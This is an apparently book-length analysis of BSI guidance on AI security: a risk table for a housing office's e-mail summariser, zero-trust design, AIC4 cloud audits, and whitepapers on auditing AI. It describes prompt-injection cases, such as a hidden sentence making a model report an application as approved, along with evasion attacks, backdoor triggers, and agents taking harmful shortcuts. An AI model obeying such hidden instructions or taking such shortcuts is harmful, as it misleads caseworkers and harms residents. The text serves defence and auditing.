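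| Risk | What could go wrong | What the office can do | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, dependence | The provider changes or withdraws the model | Ask about versions before signing, repeat its tests after each change | Keep an agreed version running |
| R2, confidentiality | The provider stores residents' messages or trains on them | Choose the provider accordingly, exclude sensitive mailboxes | Delete the messages and keep them out of training |
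| R4, output quality | A summary contains a wrong date or omits an objection | Test the system on sample messages, show the original beside the summary | Improve the model and its training data |
| R8, automation bias | Caseworkers stop opening the originals | Train staff and set rules for checking | Offer better explanations of outputs |
| R17, poisoned training data | Certain words trigger a false summary | Ask where the data came from, run tests | Check and protect the training data |
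| R28, hidden instructions | A sender manipulates the summary or tries to obtain data | Restrict the application's rights, filter inputs and outputs | Train the model to resist such instructions |

The office has the most control over R28. It can't avoid untrusted sources, because anyone can write to it, but it can remove the other two conditions for data theft. If the application processes each message separately, an instruction in one e-mail can't reach the contents of another. If the application isn't allowed to send mail or open web addresses, and displays summaries as plain text without loading images, it has no obvious way to pass anything on.

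The sender can still manipulate the summary of his own message. Alef and Ibisch show how this might look in a building department. An applicant hides a sentence in the documents for an extension, claiming that they meet all the legal requirements and that the office must approve the application at once. The language model checking the documents then outputs that the application is approved. In the housing office, a similar sentence could make a weak claim for benefits look settled. The harm is considerable if the summary goes straight into the file, but small if a caseworker decides from the original.

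Accidental errors also remain. If reading an e-mail takes two minutes and reading a summary takes thirty seconds, summaries of 400 e-mails a day save ten hours of work. If 1% of the summaries contain a serious error, there are four such errors a day. Caseworkers who compare one summary in ten with the original spend 80 minutes a day and find on average 0.4 of these errors, so 3.6 go undetected. Checking every summary would find nearly all of them but take longer than working without the model.

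The office has to decide whether saving eight hours and forty minutes of work a day justifies misunderstanding 3.6 residents. That might be reasonable if staff use the summaries only to sort the mail and later read every message in full. It would be hard to defend if an overlooked objection caused a resident to miss a legal deadline. The 1% is an assumption, and the BSI's list contains no figure to replace it. The office can get one only by testing the system on its own kind of mail.

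It should also keep each summary with the original message. Generative models often use random components, so the same e-mail may produce a different summary the next time (R7). Without the saved copy, nobody could reconstruct what the caseworker saw.

### Later guidance for applications

Three later publications go into more detail on systems built around a language model. The BSI wrote two of them with ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency.

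*AI Coding Assistants* (2024) covers programs that help developers write code. The BSI describes it as a set of recommendations covering opportunities, risks and concrete countermeasures, and slides by the BSI (2025) list managers and developers as its readers. Alt and colleagues drew on it for the risks of insecure generated code and invented software packages. Coding assistants are a good test of the general list because a plausible error can end up in a product that thousands of people use.

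The other joint paper is ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. It is from 2025, although ANSSI's web page is dated 12 May 2026. A database at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia lists it with the subtitle *Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems*. Zero trust is an older idea from network security. It means that no component gets access merely because it is already inside the system. The paper applies this idea to language models in six design principles, each with risk scenarios and countermeasures. It recommends limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions.

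In the housing office, zero trust would mean that the mail server checks every request from the summarising application. If the model produces a command to forward the inbox, the server rejects it because the application lacks permission. This protection works even if the model fails to detect the injection. Zero trust is the most convincing answer to indirect prompt injections in the BSI's guidance, although it can't prevent a misleading summary.

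In November 2025 the BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. It uses "evasion" broadly, to include hidden instructions. According to the announcement, quoted by Security Affairs, the paper is mainly for developers and IT managers who operate a pre-trained model. It combines technical filters with careful prompt design and organisational rules, and includes a checklist of basic measures.

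The BSI compiled the paper from public sources. According to a summary in the Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the BSI also verified that the countermeasures already exist in tools or software libraries. This helps developers who are short of time, but it doesn't show that the countermeasures are effective. A filter can be easy to install and still miss most attacks. Since no single measure is sufficient, completing the checklist doesn't prove that a system is secure.

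### The missing probabilities and thresholds

Alt and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the 28 risks or set pass marks for the 20 countermeasures. They explain that not all of the information is relevant to every use, and that how people assess risks and which ones they accept depend on the application and its users. They offer the document as a basis for a systematic risk analysis that readers must carry out themselves. They also warn that some risk may remain even if readers implement every countermeasure, because part of it comes from properties that cannot be removed without limiting what the models can do.

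This is consistent with what the BSI told the Bundestag in 2023. It wanted regulation to depend on the application, and it saw no point in separate rules for generative and other AI.

In the same answers, the office gave the lack of suitable test methods and tools as another reason, perhaps a more important one. Von Twickel also conceded this lack that year. The office nevertheless opposed the six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4 that an open letter had demanded, arguing that nobody could effectively monitor compliance. It wanted to keep such models out of critical areas until they had passed effective tests. Together, these positions imply a fairly strict rule that powerful models should not be used in critical areas as long as effective tests are missing.

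The variety of uses explains why the BSI sets no universal threshold, but not why it gives no measurements. It could have reported how often known attacks succeeded in published experiments, or marked the countermeasures with the strongest evidence. Instead, a well-tested defence gets the same cross as a promising idea, so a reader who can afford only three countermeasures gets little help in choosing them.

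Some of the measures are much easier to turn into criteria than others. For example, the advice to restrict an application's rights (M17) could become the criterion that the e-mail summariser can't send messages or open web addresses. An auditor can check this in the mail server and network configuration, and the result holds for every incoming e-mail, including those that use new attack methods.

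The advice to increase the model's robustness (M9) is harder to check. Suppose an auditor sends 200 messages with hidden instructions and the model obeys none of them. If the messages were a random sample of all attacks, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 1.5%. But attackers search for the rare message that works, just as they do with images. A supplier's report that its model blocked 99% of test attacks therefore deserves less weight than evidence that a successful attack would achieve nothing.

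### Models that act as agents

By 2026 many organisations use language models as agents, which plan a task, operate other programs and carry out several steps without asking a person each time. Version 2.0 has no separate entry for agents. In its questions for the 2023 hearing, the Bundestag asked about agents as a possible next stage of generative AI, but the BSI did not answer that question or several others on economic and technical developments.

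Some of the existing entries fit agents well. R3 includes applications that can act on their own and make unwanted purchases or delete e-mails. R16 covers applications that run model-generated code, which can damage the underlying system. R28 describes an attacker's instructions causing a chat history to be sent from the victim's mailbox. Countermeasure M17 recommends clear boundaries between the model and other programs and suggests that users confirm critical actions.

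That last suggestion works better for a single action than for an agent's long series of actions. A person can reasonably be asked to confirm one bank transfer. If an agent takes 300 small steps, asking about each one defeats the purpose of using an agent, and people who have already clicked "confirm" fifty times are unlikely to read the next request. The list includes no advice on which steps need approval.

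The list also has no entry for errors that build up over a long task or for agents that pass manipulated instructions to each other. Nor does it address an agent that takes a harmful shortcut despite clear instructions and no attack. That case would have to go under "incorrect response to inputs", which suits a misunderstood question better than a series of actions that look deliberate. Logging remains optional, although nobody can reconstruct what an agent did without it.

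The BSI's newer material partly makes up for this. Alef and Ibisch warn municipalities that agents increase existing risks such as prompt injection and also bring a lack of transparency and unclear responsibilities. The zero-trust paper covers agents from the start. Syrko Kulas, a research officer at the federal Cyberagentur, likewise wants developers to treat agents as security-critical from the beginning, because agents can trigger actions as well as make recommendations. Version 2.0 on its own covers most of the ways to attack an agent but gives too little guidance on how to supervise one.

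In the presentation for municipalities, the risk analysis begins with the question of whether a task needs AI at all. Alef and Ibisch use the checking of application documents as an example. Ordinary software can check whether an applicant has filled in every required field. A language model is useful for highlighting the relevant passages of a long document for staff. They reject an agent that makes payments based on what it reads, because they consider the risk of a wrong transfer unacceptable. The BSI is also preparing a minimum standard for using AI applications and models from outside providers.

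## The AI cloud catalogue AIC4: criteria, auditors and reports

The housing office in the previous example could limit what its e-mail application was allowed to do, but it depended on the provider to check the training data and make the model harder to manipulate. Many organisations that rent AI as a cloud service are in this position. They suffer the consequences when the model fails, but the provider has most of the information they need to judge the risk. The BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, dated 2 February 2021, responds to this problem. It sets a baseline level of security for services that use standard machine learning methods. Customers use the auditor's report on a service in their own risk analysis.

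An audit against common criteria produces one report that the provider can give to all its customers. The BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020), the general cloud catalogue on which AIC4 builds, describes the problems with having each customer send the provider a list of questions instead. Answering every customer separately is inefficient for the provider, and the answers aren't binding enough for the customer. Answers from different providers also vary in depth, which makes them hard to compare.

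The BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a web page of questions and answers, suggests considering AIC4 when machine learning could affect the information security of the service, or when customers need to know how the provider uses machine learning before they can judge whether the service suits them. A service that uses machine learning to decide whether a login attempt is genuine would clearly qualify, but a photo storage service that uses it only to suggest album titles would hardly do so.

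### An extension of C5

The BSI first published C5, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, in 2016. The 2020 version covers 17 areas, including staff, physical security, encryption, suppliers and requests for data from investigating authorities. Its basic criteria are the minimum for information with normal protection needs. A provider can add stricter criteria to the audit to attract customers with more sensitive data.

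In the foreword to C5:2020, the BSI's president at the time wrote that the office had defined security goals and let providers decide how to reach them. Cloud systems vary so much that individual measures are hard to standardise. The same is true of machine learning, where a defence that works for a small image classifier may be useless for speech recognition.

AIC4 contains only AI-specific criteria. C5 covers the physical security of the data centre, which also protects the model, since anyone who steals a server also gets the model stored on it. The BSI therefore advises customers to ask for both reports. In principle, it would also allow AIC4 to be combined with another comparable cloud catalogue. The audit firm KPMG, which sells AIC4 audits, is stricter and considers a valid C5 attestation a precondition.

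### The seven areas

*Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021) lists 39 criteria in seven areas, plus preliminary criteria that refer to C5. The study comes from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, and Microsoft, a large cloud provider, sponsored it.

| Area | Criteria | What the provider mainly has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security and robustness | 7 | Monitor threats, test the model with attacks, take countermeasures |
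| Performance and functionality | 10 | Set performance goals, choose and train a suitable model, monitor it in operation |
| Reliability | 6 | Log requests, handle security incidents, back up the data and the model |
| Data quality | 6 | Define requirements for data and labels, check the data against them |
| Data management | 4 | Control access to data, document its origin, assess its credibility |
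| Explainability | 2 | Analyse how much explanation the use requires, test whether the service provides it |
| Bias | 4 | Look for possible bias, measure it, reduce it, check again regularly |

A typical criterion requires the provider to do something but lets it set its own standard. Suppose a cloud provider offers car insurers a service that estimates repair costs from photographs of the damage. The data quality criteria require the provider to define requirements for its labels. It might decide that two experts must estimate the cost for each training photograph and that their figures may differ by at most 10%. The provider chooses the 10% itself because, as Mock and colleagues point out, the BSI does not specify metrics or target values.

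AIC4's criteria on security and robustness are the closest to the BSI's threat lists. A written policy on attacks is not enough to meet them, because the provider has to test both the training process and the finished model with specially designed attacks, for example with manipulated training data (poisoning) or manipulated inputs (evasion).

The performance and functionality area has the most criteria and covers many failures that can happen without an attacker. One is overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The provider must also review the service using user feedback and failure reports, and people must be able to change the service's decisions.

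The reliability criteria require the provider to log relevant data and, where applicable, to monitor requests to the model. If one account sends 5,000 nearly identical photographs of the same door, its user may be looking for an attack that works or trying to copy the model. AIC4 is stricter about logging than the BSI's later list of generative model risks, which treats detailed logging of an application's actions as optional.

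Berghoff and colleagues described in 2020 how a data set can arrive unaltered and still have been bad from the start. AIC4's data management criteria only partly solve this problem. They require the provider to document where data came from and assess how credible it is. According to Mock and colleagues, credibility here relates especially to confidentiality and integrity, which the provider protects with access controls and encryption. These measures don't reveal whether a supplier labelled photographs carelessly, which the data quality criteria are more likely to catch.

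Two of the areas cover less than their names suggest. Providers must control access to their data (criterion DM-02) and consider attacks that extract data from the model, but an AIC4 audit does not establish whether they handle personal data lawfully. The BSI includes bias only where it affects information security, and again leaves ethical questions aside. If face recognition at a company's entrance confuses members of one ethnic group with each other more often, strangers can get in more easily, so the bias clearly belongs in the audit. A service for banks that wrongly rejects more loan applications from women may be just as unfair, but its bias is much harder to connect with information security.

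### An evasion attack, from the risk policy to the customer

The BSI uses risk management to explain how the two catalogues fit together. Criterion OIS-06 of C5:2020 requires the provider to have documented rules for handling risks. Under these rules, the provider identifies risks to its information and names an owner for each one. It estimates how likely the risk is and how much damage it could do, compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and decides on measures. The risk owner approves the measures and accepts the remaining risk.

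Criterion OIS-07 requires the provider to apply these rules at least once a year. It lists matters to consider, such as attacks through interfaces that are open to the internet and dependence on subcontractors. The list doesn't include manipulated photographs, so a provider could meet both criteria without considering evasion attacks. SR-02, a criterion of AIC4, closes this gap by requiring the provider to include AI-specific attacks in its risk management.

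The provider of the repair cost service would now have to consider a dishonest claimant who alters a photograph so that the model estimates €6,000 for a €600 dent. Suppose the provider tests the model with 1,000 altered photographs and 300 of them succeed. It retrains the model on such photographs, which reduces the number to 80. It also decides that the insurer's staff should check every estimate above €5,000. The risk owner accepts the remaining risk, and the provider documents the tests, the measures and the decision.

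The auditor examines these documents and checks that the measures exist, usually by reviewing the provider's work rather than repeating it. The insurer then learns from the report that 8% of the test attacks still worked and that the provider is relying on the insurer's own staff to check expensive claims. C5 requires the provider to describe such assumptions about what customers will do, but an insurer that doesn't read the report may never find out about them.

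An insurer that reads the report can roughly estimate its losses. Suppose 50 claimants a year try the trick, keeping their estimates just below €5,000 to avoid the check, and 8% succeed. The insurer then loses about €4,300 on each of four claims, or about €17,200 a year. It may accept that loss if the service saves several salaries. A company that used the same service to approve payments for damaged ships, without human review, would probably reach a different conclusion from the same report.

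The calculation is only as accurate as the 8% figure, and real attackers may find better attacks than the provider did. Another problem is that the risk owner who accepts the residual risk works for the provider, while the insurer pays the false claims. The BSI openly tells customers that they bear any residual risk themselves.

### Explainability

The two criteria on explainability, EX-01 and EX-02, give the provider even more freedom. The provider analyses whether users need explanations of the model's results and, if they do, takes suitable measures. The audit report must document the need, the measures and their limitations. The BSI asks for particular transparency here because so much of the content depends on the provider's decisions.

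An insurer that pays a customer less than the garage charged will have to justify the amount, so it needs to know which dents and scratches the model counted. The provider might mark the relevant parts of each photograph, and it would then have to state the method's limitations, for instance that the marks sometimes include reflections. Or the provider might decide that the estimates are only a rough guide and need no explanation. If it gives good reasons for this, it can meet both criteria without explaining any of the estimates. The insurer can find this out from the report before it signs a contract, but it still won't have the explanations it needs.

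### How an audit under ISAE 3000 works

AIC4 uses the same kind of audit as C5. Public accountants carry it out under ISAE 3000, the international standard for reports on matters other than financial accounts. The BSI requires "reasonable assurance", the higher of the standard's two levels, so the auditor must gather enough evidence to state a positive conclusion with confidence, though not certainty.

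Most audits start with a system description written by the provider. It covers the service and its technical components, the applicable criteria, and the provider's controls and subcontractors. A control is any measure that makes an unwanted event less likely or reveals it afterwards, such as a rule that no new model goes into operation without an attack test. The provider's management signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable, and the auditor checks this statement for material errors.

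Misleading generalisations also count as material errors. For example, the auditor should object if the provider of the repair cost service describes its model as "robust against manipulation" after testing it only with blurred photographs. A provider without a sufficiently detailed description can choose a direct audit, in which the auditor collects the information by interviewing staff and reading records.

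#### Type 1 and type 2

A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. The auditor checks that they are in place and would meet the criteria if they worked as described. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, often a year.

Suppose the provider releases 24 new versions of its model in a year and has a rule that each must pass an attack test first. For a type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor confirms that the rule exists and that the test is set up. For a type 2 report, the auditor also looks at the records of individual releases. If the provider skipped the test twice and the auditor examines six releases chosen at random, the probability of missing both is

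(18 · 17) / (24 · 23) ≈ 55%.

An auditor can avoid this by examining all 24, which is easy if the records are digital. With thousands of events, such as changes to access rights, auditors usually have to rely on samples.

The BSI considers type 2 necessary for a meaningful result. It accepts type 1 only for the first audit of a service and never several times in a row. This restriction makes sense especially for AI, because a provider can prepare a good test procedure for a single date and abandon it when the next release is late.

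Two C5 attestations show the difference between type 1 and type 2. In *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026), the German cloud provider centron announces that the audit firm ADVANTA confirmed in a report of 12 June 2026 that the company meets the C5 criteria. The attestation is of type 1, so it doesn't show how the controls worked over the preceding months. HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025) on the Polish provider CloudFerro is of type 2 and covers the basic criteria for the period from 8 June 2023 to 7 June 2024. Anyone reading it in June 2025 was relying on an assessment of a period that had ended a year earlier.

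#### Deviations and the auditor's opinion

A deviation is a case in which a control was unsuitable or did not work as described. The auditor asks management about the cause, looks at how the provider responded and checks whether another control made up for the deviation. If the provider did not run the attack test on two versions before release, but kept them from customers until a weekly test had covered them, the auditor may decide that the provider still meets the criterion. Otherwise the auditor has to consider qualifying the opinion, which means stating an exception to it.

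A report with an unqualified opinion can therefore still list deviations. The provider has to explain how and by when it will correct each one, and say whether an earlier report already mentioned it. The auditor does not verify these explanations, so a promised correction remains unconfirmed until the next audit.

Customers find the deviations in the part of the report that lists each criterion with the provider's controls, the auditor's tests and the results. This is the most useful part, and customers who see only a one-page confirmation or a logo on a website miss it. The other main parts are the auditor's opinion, management's statement and the system description.

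A type 2 report must also describe significant incidents. C5:2020 lists failures to provide the agreed availability, unauthorised access to customers' stored data, and damage to that data which the safeguards failed to prevent. A successful evasion attack doesn't quite fit any of these, because the stored photograph may be exactly the one the claimant sent. It fits better under AIC4's separate criterion on handling AI-specific security incidents.

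#### Subcontractors

Providers often build their services on those of other companies. C5:2020 lets the provider choose between two methods of covering these subcontractors in the audit. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the subcontractor does and how the provider monitors it, but leaves out the subcontractor's controls.

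A conventional cloud service's subcontractor may only run the building and the servers, but an AI service's subcontractor may supply the model. If the repair cost service sends every photograph to another company's image model, a carve-out report shows how the provider supervises that company, but not how that company protected its training data or tested the model against attacks. An insurer in this position should also ask for the model supplier's report, if there is one.

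#### The BSI's part and the auditor's

The BSI writes the criteria and describes how auditors might apply them. It does not select or recommend auditors, take part in audits, receive the reports or review them. Nobody has to tell it that an AIC4 audit has taken place. The foreword to C5:2020 gives a practical reason for leaving audits to accountants: cloud services are mostly global, and a national authority could hardly carry out all the audits alone.

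The auditor has a professional duty to be independent, but works for the provider, not its customers. Financial audits work the same way, since a company commissions the audit of its own accounts. With AIC4, however, customers cannot turn to an authority that has already looked at the report. The BSI says the report's usefulness depends on its quality and completeness, and on the auditor's qualifications and independence.

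For C5, the BSI expects the people who supervise and review the audit to have three years of experience with IT audits, or one of several certificates in IT auditing, information security or cloud security. Neither the experience nor the certificates show that someone can assess an attack on a neural network. AIC4 has its own recommendations for auditors, and a customer would benefit from asking which members of the audit team understood the attack tests.

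### What a clean report proves

Suppose two companies, North and South, offer the repair cost service. North accepts the remaining risk when fewer than 10% of its test attacks succeed, while South accepts it when fewer than 40% do. Both analyse the risk, test their models, take countermeasures and document everything. Both can receive an unqualified opinion unless the auditor finds South's countermeasures inappropriate.

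Even the percentages may be misleading, because North may have allowed changes of only two brightness levels per pixel and South changes of eight. South could then have the more robust model. AIC4 doesn't prescribe how strong the attacks must be or what share of them may succeed.

The BSI warns that a service can have an AIC4 report without its robustness, performance, data quality or explainability being adequate for a particular use. It also says it is an open question how far auditors can audit robustness and explainability, even though the catalogue has criteria on both. This explains why so many of those criteria concern what the provider analysed and did.

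According to Mock and colleagues, the difficulty arises because most of the properties people want from AI systems have no obvious method of measurement, and because the requirements depend heavily on the use. They distinguish the quality of an AI system from the quality of the organisation behind it. In their view, a certified management system for AI helps, but isn't enough to show that the AI system is trustworthy. They were writing about a draft international standard, but the point also applies to much of AIC4, because a conscientious company can still produce a weak model if nobody knows how to make a better one.

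The BSI responds that transparency lets customers judge for themselves. The provider is supposed to report what form of robustness its service has, how far it ensures this and where the limits are. The customer then compares this with the intended use. This approach has considerable merit, since no single limit suits every use. An insurer that compares the reports of North and South also learns much more than it could from their advertising, and the management of each provider has signed a statement about the contents.

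But the argument only holds if the customer can do the comparison. A large insurer may employ someone who notices that the two companies used different attack strengths and asks for the missing figures. A housing office with one IT specialist probably doesn't, and is likely to treat the unqualified opinion as a seal of approval. The report may not contain enough detail either. C5:2020 allows the system description to leave out aspects that matter only to individual customers, and it tells providers to describe incidents without revealing weaknesses that attackers could use. An exact account of which attacks succeed against a machine learning model would help attackers as well as careful customers.

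Reports also go out of date quickly. Mock and colleagues note that providers update AI services often, so a single audit may not be appropriate, and that experts have not agreed on how long test results remain valid. At 24 releases a year, an insurer that receives a report three months after the audit period ends is already using a service about six versions newer than the last one audited. The BSI recommends asking for new reports regularly, for example every year. Yearly reports work for the provider's procedures, which change slowly, but they can't give current figures for a model that changes every two weeks.

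A type 2 report with an unqualified opinion is still valuable evidence. It shows that an outside auditor with a reputation to lose checked whether the provider looked for AI-specific attacks and acted on what it found, over a period of months rather than on a single day. A provider that has never considered poisoning would have great difficulty getting such a report. However, the report can't establish that the model will withstand an attack.

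### Comparison with the ALTAI questionnaire

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), from the European Commission's expert group on AI, is a list of questions that companies use to assess the risks of their own AI systems. The group's requirements cover human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

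The BSI describes ALTAI as a flexible tool whose questions an auditor can't formally check. AIC4 deals only with the information security of cloud services, but its criteria are suitable for an audit. Mock and colleagues conclude that AIC4 essentially adapts the expert group's requirements to the cloud. This slightly overstates the match, because none of AIC4's seven areas concerns the environment or society.

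ALTAI and AIC4 are useful together. An insurer that works through ALTAI will have to consider how well its system is protected against manipulated inputs. If it rents the model, it can't answer this from its own knowledge, but an AIC4 report gives it better evidence than the provider's advertising. The insurer has to find its own answers to questions such as how the system will affect the jobs of its claims staff.

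### Gaps in the catalogue and its present state

The BSI wrote AIC4 mainly for deep neural networks and for methods that combine many decision trees, such as random forests. Typical uses are image recognition and the processing of text and speech. AIC4 does not explicitly focus on federated learning or reinforcement learning. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without handing over their data. A provider that never sees the data can't check its quality in the usual way, so the data management criteria would need changes. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, so it can learn unwanted behaviour from an attacker or a badly designed reward without any change to a stored data set.

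The omission of reinforcement learning has become more serious since 2021, because developers now routinely use it to train large language models. An auditor can still apply many of the criteria to a chatbot, including those on logging, access controls and attack tests. But the provider and the auditor have to work out for themselves how to examine the rewards.

The BSI gives conflicting answers about whether it will fill these gaps. In one, it promises to address both methods when it revises the catalogue. In another, it says it has decided not to update AIC4 because international work on test criteria and methods is still in progress and changing rapidly. The second answer seems to be the current position, since the 2021 version is still the only one. Waiting for international standards is reasonable, but meanwhile auditors have only a catalogue that predates the spread of generative AI.

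AIC4 has no certification procedure, although the BSI wants the catalogue to contribute to future European schemes. KPMG offers to help providers obtain "AIC4 certification", but providers receive an attestation instead.

It is hard to find out which providers have an AIC4 report. The BSI receives no notice of audits, so it has no basis for a list, and KPMG's advertisement names no provider that has completed one. C5 attestations, such as those of centron and CloudFerro, are much easier to find. This suggests that fewer providers have had an AIC4 audit than a C5 audit, but some may show their AIC4 reports only to customers who ask.

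Legal pressure probably explains much of the difference. According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, Germany's digital healthcare system requires a type 2 attestation under C5, and the catalogue is also often decisive for banks and public authorities. AIC4 has remained voluntary. Audits are also expensive. heise online considers C5 manageable mainly for established companies, and a small AI company that has just paid for a C5 audit is unlikely to pay for another without a good reason.

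In April 2026 the BSI published C5:2026, which replaces the 2020 version of C5. heise online reports that the new edition divides criteria into sub-criteria and has more precise requirements for containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run). It also covers encryption that should withstand future quantum computers and includes a German interpretation of the planned EU certification scheme for cloud services. A machine-readable version is to follow, which should help providers and auditors automate some of the work.

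Reports take time to reflect the change, and the attestation that centron received in June 2026 still refers to C5:2020. AIC4's preliminary criteria also refer to the 2020 version, so an auditor who combines AIC4 with C5:2026 will have to check that each reference still leads to the right requirement. The audit method will outlast the catalogue, since the BSI has also adopted it for the draft A5.

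## What can be audited: the whitepapers with TÜV and Fraunhofer HHI

In its answers about AIC4, the BSI left open how far auditors can examine robustness and explainability. It had put that question to outside experts before publishing the catalogue. On 6 October 2020 the BSI, the TÜV association and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) held a workshop on auditing AI systems, in Berlin and online. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, reviewed what auditors could and could not check at the time. A second workshop followed on 26 October 2021, and Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) tried to express the answer as a table of scores in a second whitepaper of the same title.

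The partners brought different kinds of experience. The BSI had worked with the TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) on requirements for AI in transport since mid-2019, and the association announced a joint expert group on the safety of AI products in a press notice. HHI is a centre of research on explainable AI. According to Fraunhofer HHI (2021), it also helps develop an audit procedure for medical AI in a focus group of two United Nations agencies.

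The 2021 paper has 22 authors, nine of whom worked for the TÜV association or its companies and five for the BSI. The inspection companies would like to sell AI audits, so their admission that the methods weren't ready is fairly credible.

### What auditors could check in 2021

Auditors usually examined a neural network by trying selected inputs and looking at the outputs. They could also run analysis tools on the source code. These tools can find errors in the training program but reveal little about what the network has learned.

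Researchers adapted a technique called abstract interpretation to prove that a network handles every permitted change to an input correctly, instead of testing a sample of changes. Software represents all the permitted changes as one geometric shape, calculates what each layer of the network does to that shape, and checks whether every point in the result gives the right answer.

The guarantee for the linear classifier in the section on attacks is a simple case, because a single calculation covered infinitely many altered inputs.

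With deep networks, the software has to approximate. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same value, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. Software that stores only the range of each neuron doesn't record that the two are equal, so it calculates a result between −1 and 1. If the network is safe only when the result stays below 0.5, the software can't prove the network safe, even though every input gives 0. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a network is unsafe. More precise approximations preserve such relations between neurons but take more computing power.

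In 2021 Berghoff and colleagues noted the limits on network size that the BSI quantified a year later, and work on rotated or shifted images had only just begun. The main obstacle, which faster computers would not remove, was that each proof covers only one particular input and those close to it, while an auditor would need proofs for every input the system will ever receive. They concluded that nobody could yet fully audit an AI system by formal verification.

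They were also pessimistic about finding backdoors automatically. A network learns a planted pattern in its training data the same way it learns any other. It may take a person who knows the subject to see that a yellow sticky note has nothing to do with the meaning of a stop sign.

Explanation methods have found some real faults in image classifiers. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, and another recognised pneumonia by the word "portable" on the X-rays. Some methods alter parts of the input and observe the effect, and others imitate the network with a simpler model that people can read. Methods that trace a result back through the layers need less computing power and do better on several measures of quality, but the auditor needs access to the inside of the model. None of these methods was designed to show how several areas of an image work together,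 so an auditor can use an explanation to find a fault but not to rule one out.

Where no established method applied, the authors suggested a structured case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. An assessor examining a camera that detects people on railway tracks might start with the claim that it works at night. The evidence could be a test on 5,000 night photographs, and the argument would be that these photographs represent the line on which the train will run. In a variant called defeasible reasoning, the assessor also looks for reasons why the claim might be false. For example, the photographs may all have been taken in summer, so none shows snow. This makes it harder for assessors to see only what they hope to find, but they can still miss a problem that nobody thinks of.

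The whitepaper also discusses what standard an AI system should meet if nobody can guarantee that it always works. One possible standard is that it should do better than people or existing technology, but the paper warns that a good average can hide poor results for a subgroup. Suppose a system finds 95% of skin cancers in 900 patients with light skin and 60% in 100 patients with dark skin. Its overall rate of 91.5% beats a doctor who finds 85% in both groups, but the patients with dark skin would be much better off with the doctor.

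### Simpler tasks or better technology

Berghoff and colleagues traced many of these difficulties to trade-offs between what people want from a system and what makes it possible to audit. A more complex model can do more but is harder to interpret and defend. A broader task needs more training and test data and makes verification harder. Developers save money by using other people's data and models, but these may contain backdoors. Auditors would like full access to the model, but manufacturers want to protect their intellectual property. If a manufacturer refuses access, auditors can sometimes build a substitute model and use it to prepare better attacks, as an attacker would.

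The authors recommended pursuing two strategies together. The first was to create favourable conditions for an audit. Developers and users would define the task clearly, restrict it where possible and choose a model no more complex than necessary. In an extreme case, they might decide not to use AI at all. The second was to invest in research, for example on better measures of robustness, realistic synthetic data and combinations of neural networks with other kinds of software.

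The partners planned to begin with a few critical uses of AI. They hoped to use that experience to build a toolbox of criteria and methods that auditors could adapt to other uses, and then to develop technical guidelines and eventually standards.

Restricting the task is the more practical advice, because a buyer can follow it without waiting for research. An airport can install a face recognition gate indoors under constant lighting, so no one has to prove that it works in fog. But companies often choose AI because the task is varied and hard to define. The authors expected tasks, models and data sets to become more complex, and the spread of general-purpose language models, whose tasks are barely restricted, has since confirmed this.

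### The Certification Readiness Matrix

The 2022 paper proposed a regular survey of what auditors can do, using a table called the Certification Readiness Matrix. Its rows cover the phases of the AI life cycle and the system's surroundings, meaning the organisation that runs it, the particular use and the physical world. Its seven columns cover technical aspects that Berghoff and colleagues believe an auditor can assess objectively. The questions in the right-hand column below are illustrations.

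| Aspect | What it covers | A question about an airport's face recognition gate |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks | Can someone get through with specially printed glasses? |
| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and property from harm | Can the doors injure a passenger? |
| Performance | Results on the relevant measures | How often does the gate accept the wrong person? |
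| Robustness | Coping with natural variation, including situations missing from the training data | Does it work when the evening sun shines into the camera? |
| Interpretability and explainability | People's ability to understand how the system decides | Does it respond to the face or to the background? |
| Traceability | Records of design decisions, data, models, training and operation | Which photographs did the developers use? |
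| Risk management | Finding, ranking and reducing risks | Who decided that a guard must be present? |

Robustness here covers only natural variation, which is narrower than its meaning in most BSI documents. Resistance to attackers is treated as part of security. A face recognition gate could therefore do well on robustness and still admit an attacker wearing glasses designed to fool it.

The same aspect raises different questions in different rows. For security in the data phase, an auditor would check whether someone has slipped manipulated photographs into the training set. For security in operation, the auditor would check whether the finished gate withstands attacks. An auditor may have a good method for one of these checks and none for the other.

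Each cell can receive a score from 0 (red) to 10 (green). The score measures how well auditors can examine something, not its quality. A system with a 10 for security could still be insecure, because the score would mean only that an auditor can reliably find out whether it is secure.

The whitepaper leaves out bias, data privacy and human oversight as ethical questions for others to cover, but notes that the matrix could easily include bias and privacy. The matrix currently has no column for the skin cancer system's poor results in patients with dark skin. An auditor might report them under performance, but its definition doesn't require separate figures for each group.

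#### The strong and weak columns

Traceability and risk management came out as the easiest aspects to audit, and performance was also easy to audit in some respects. Auditors have checked records and risk procedures for decades, and much of that experience carries over to AI. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability still needed the most work. Berghoff and colleagues thought breakthroughs that would make these four fully auditable were unlikely in the near future.

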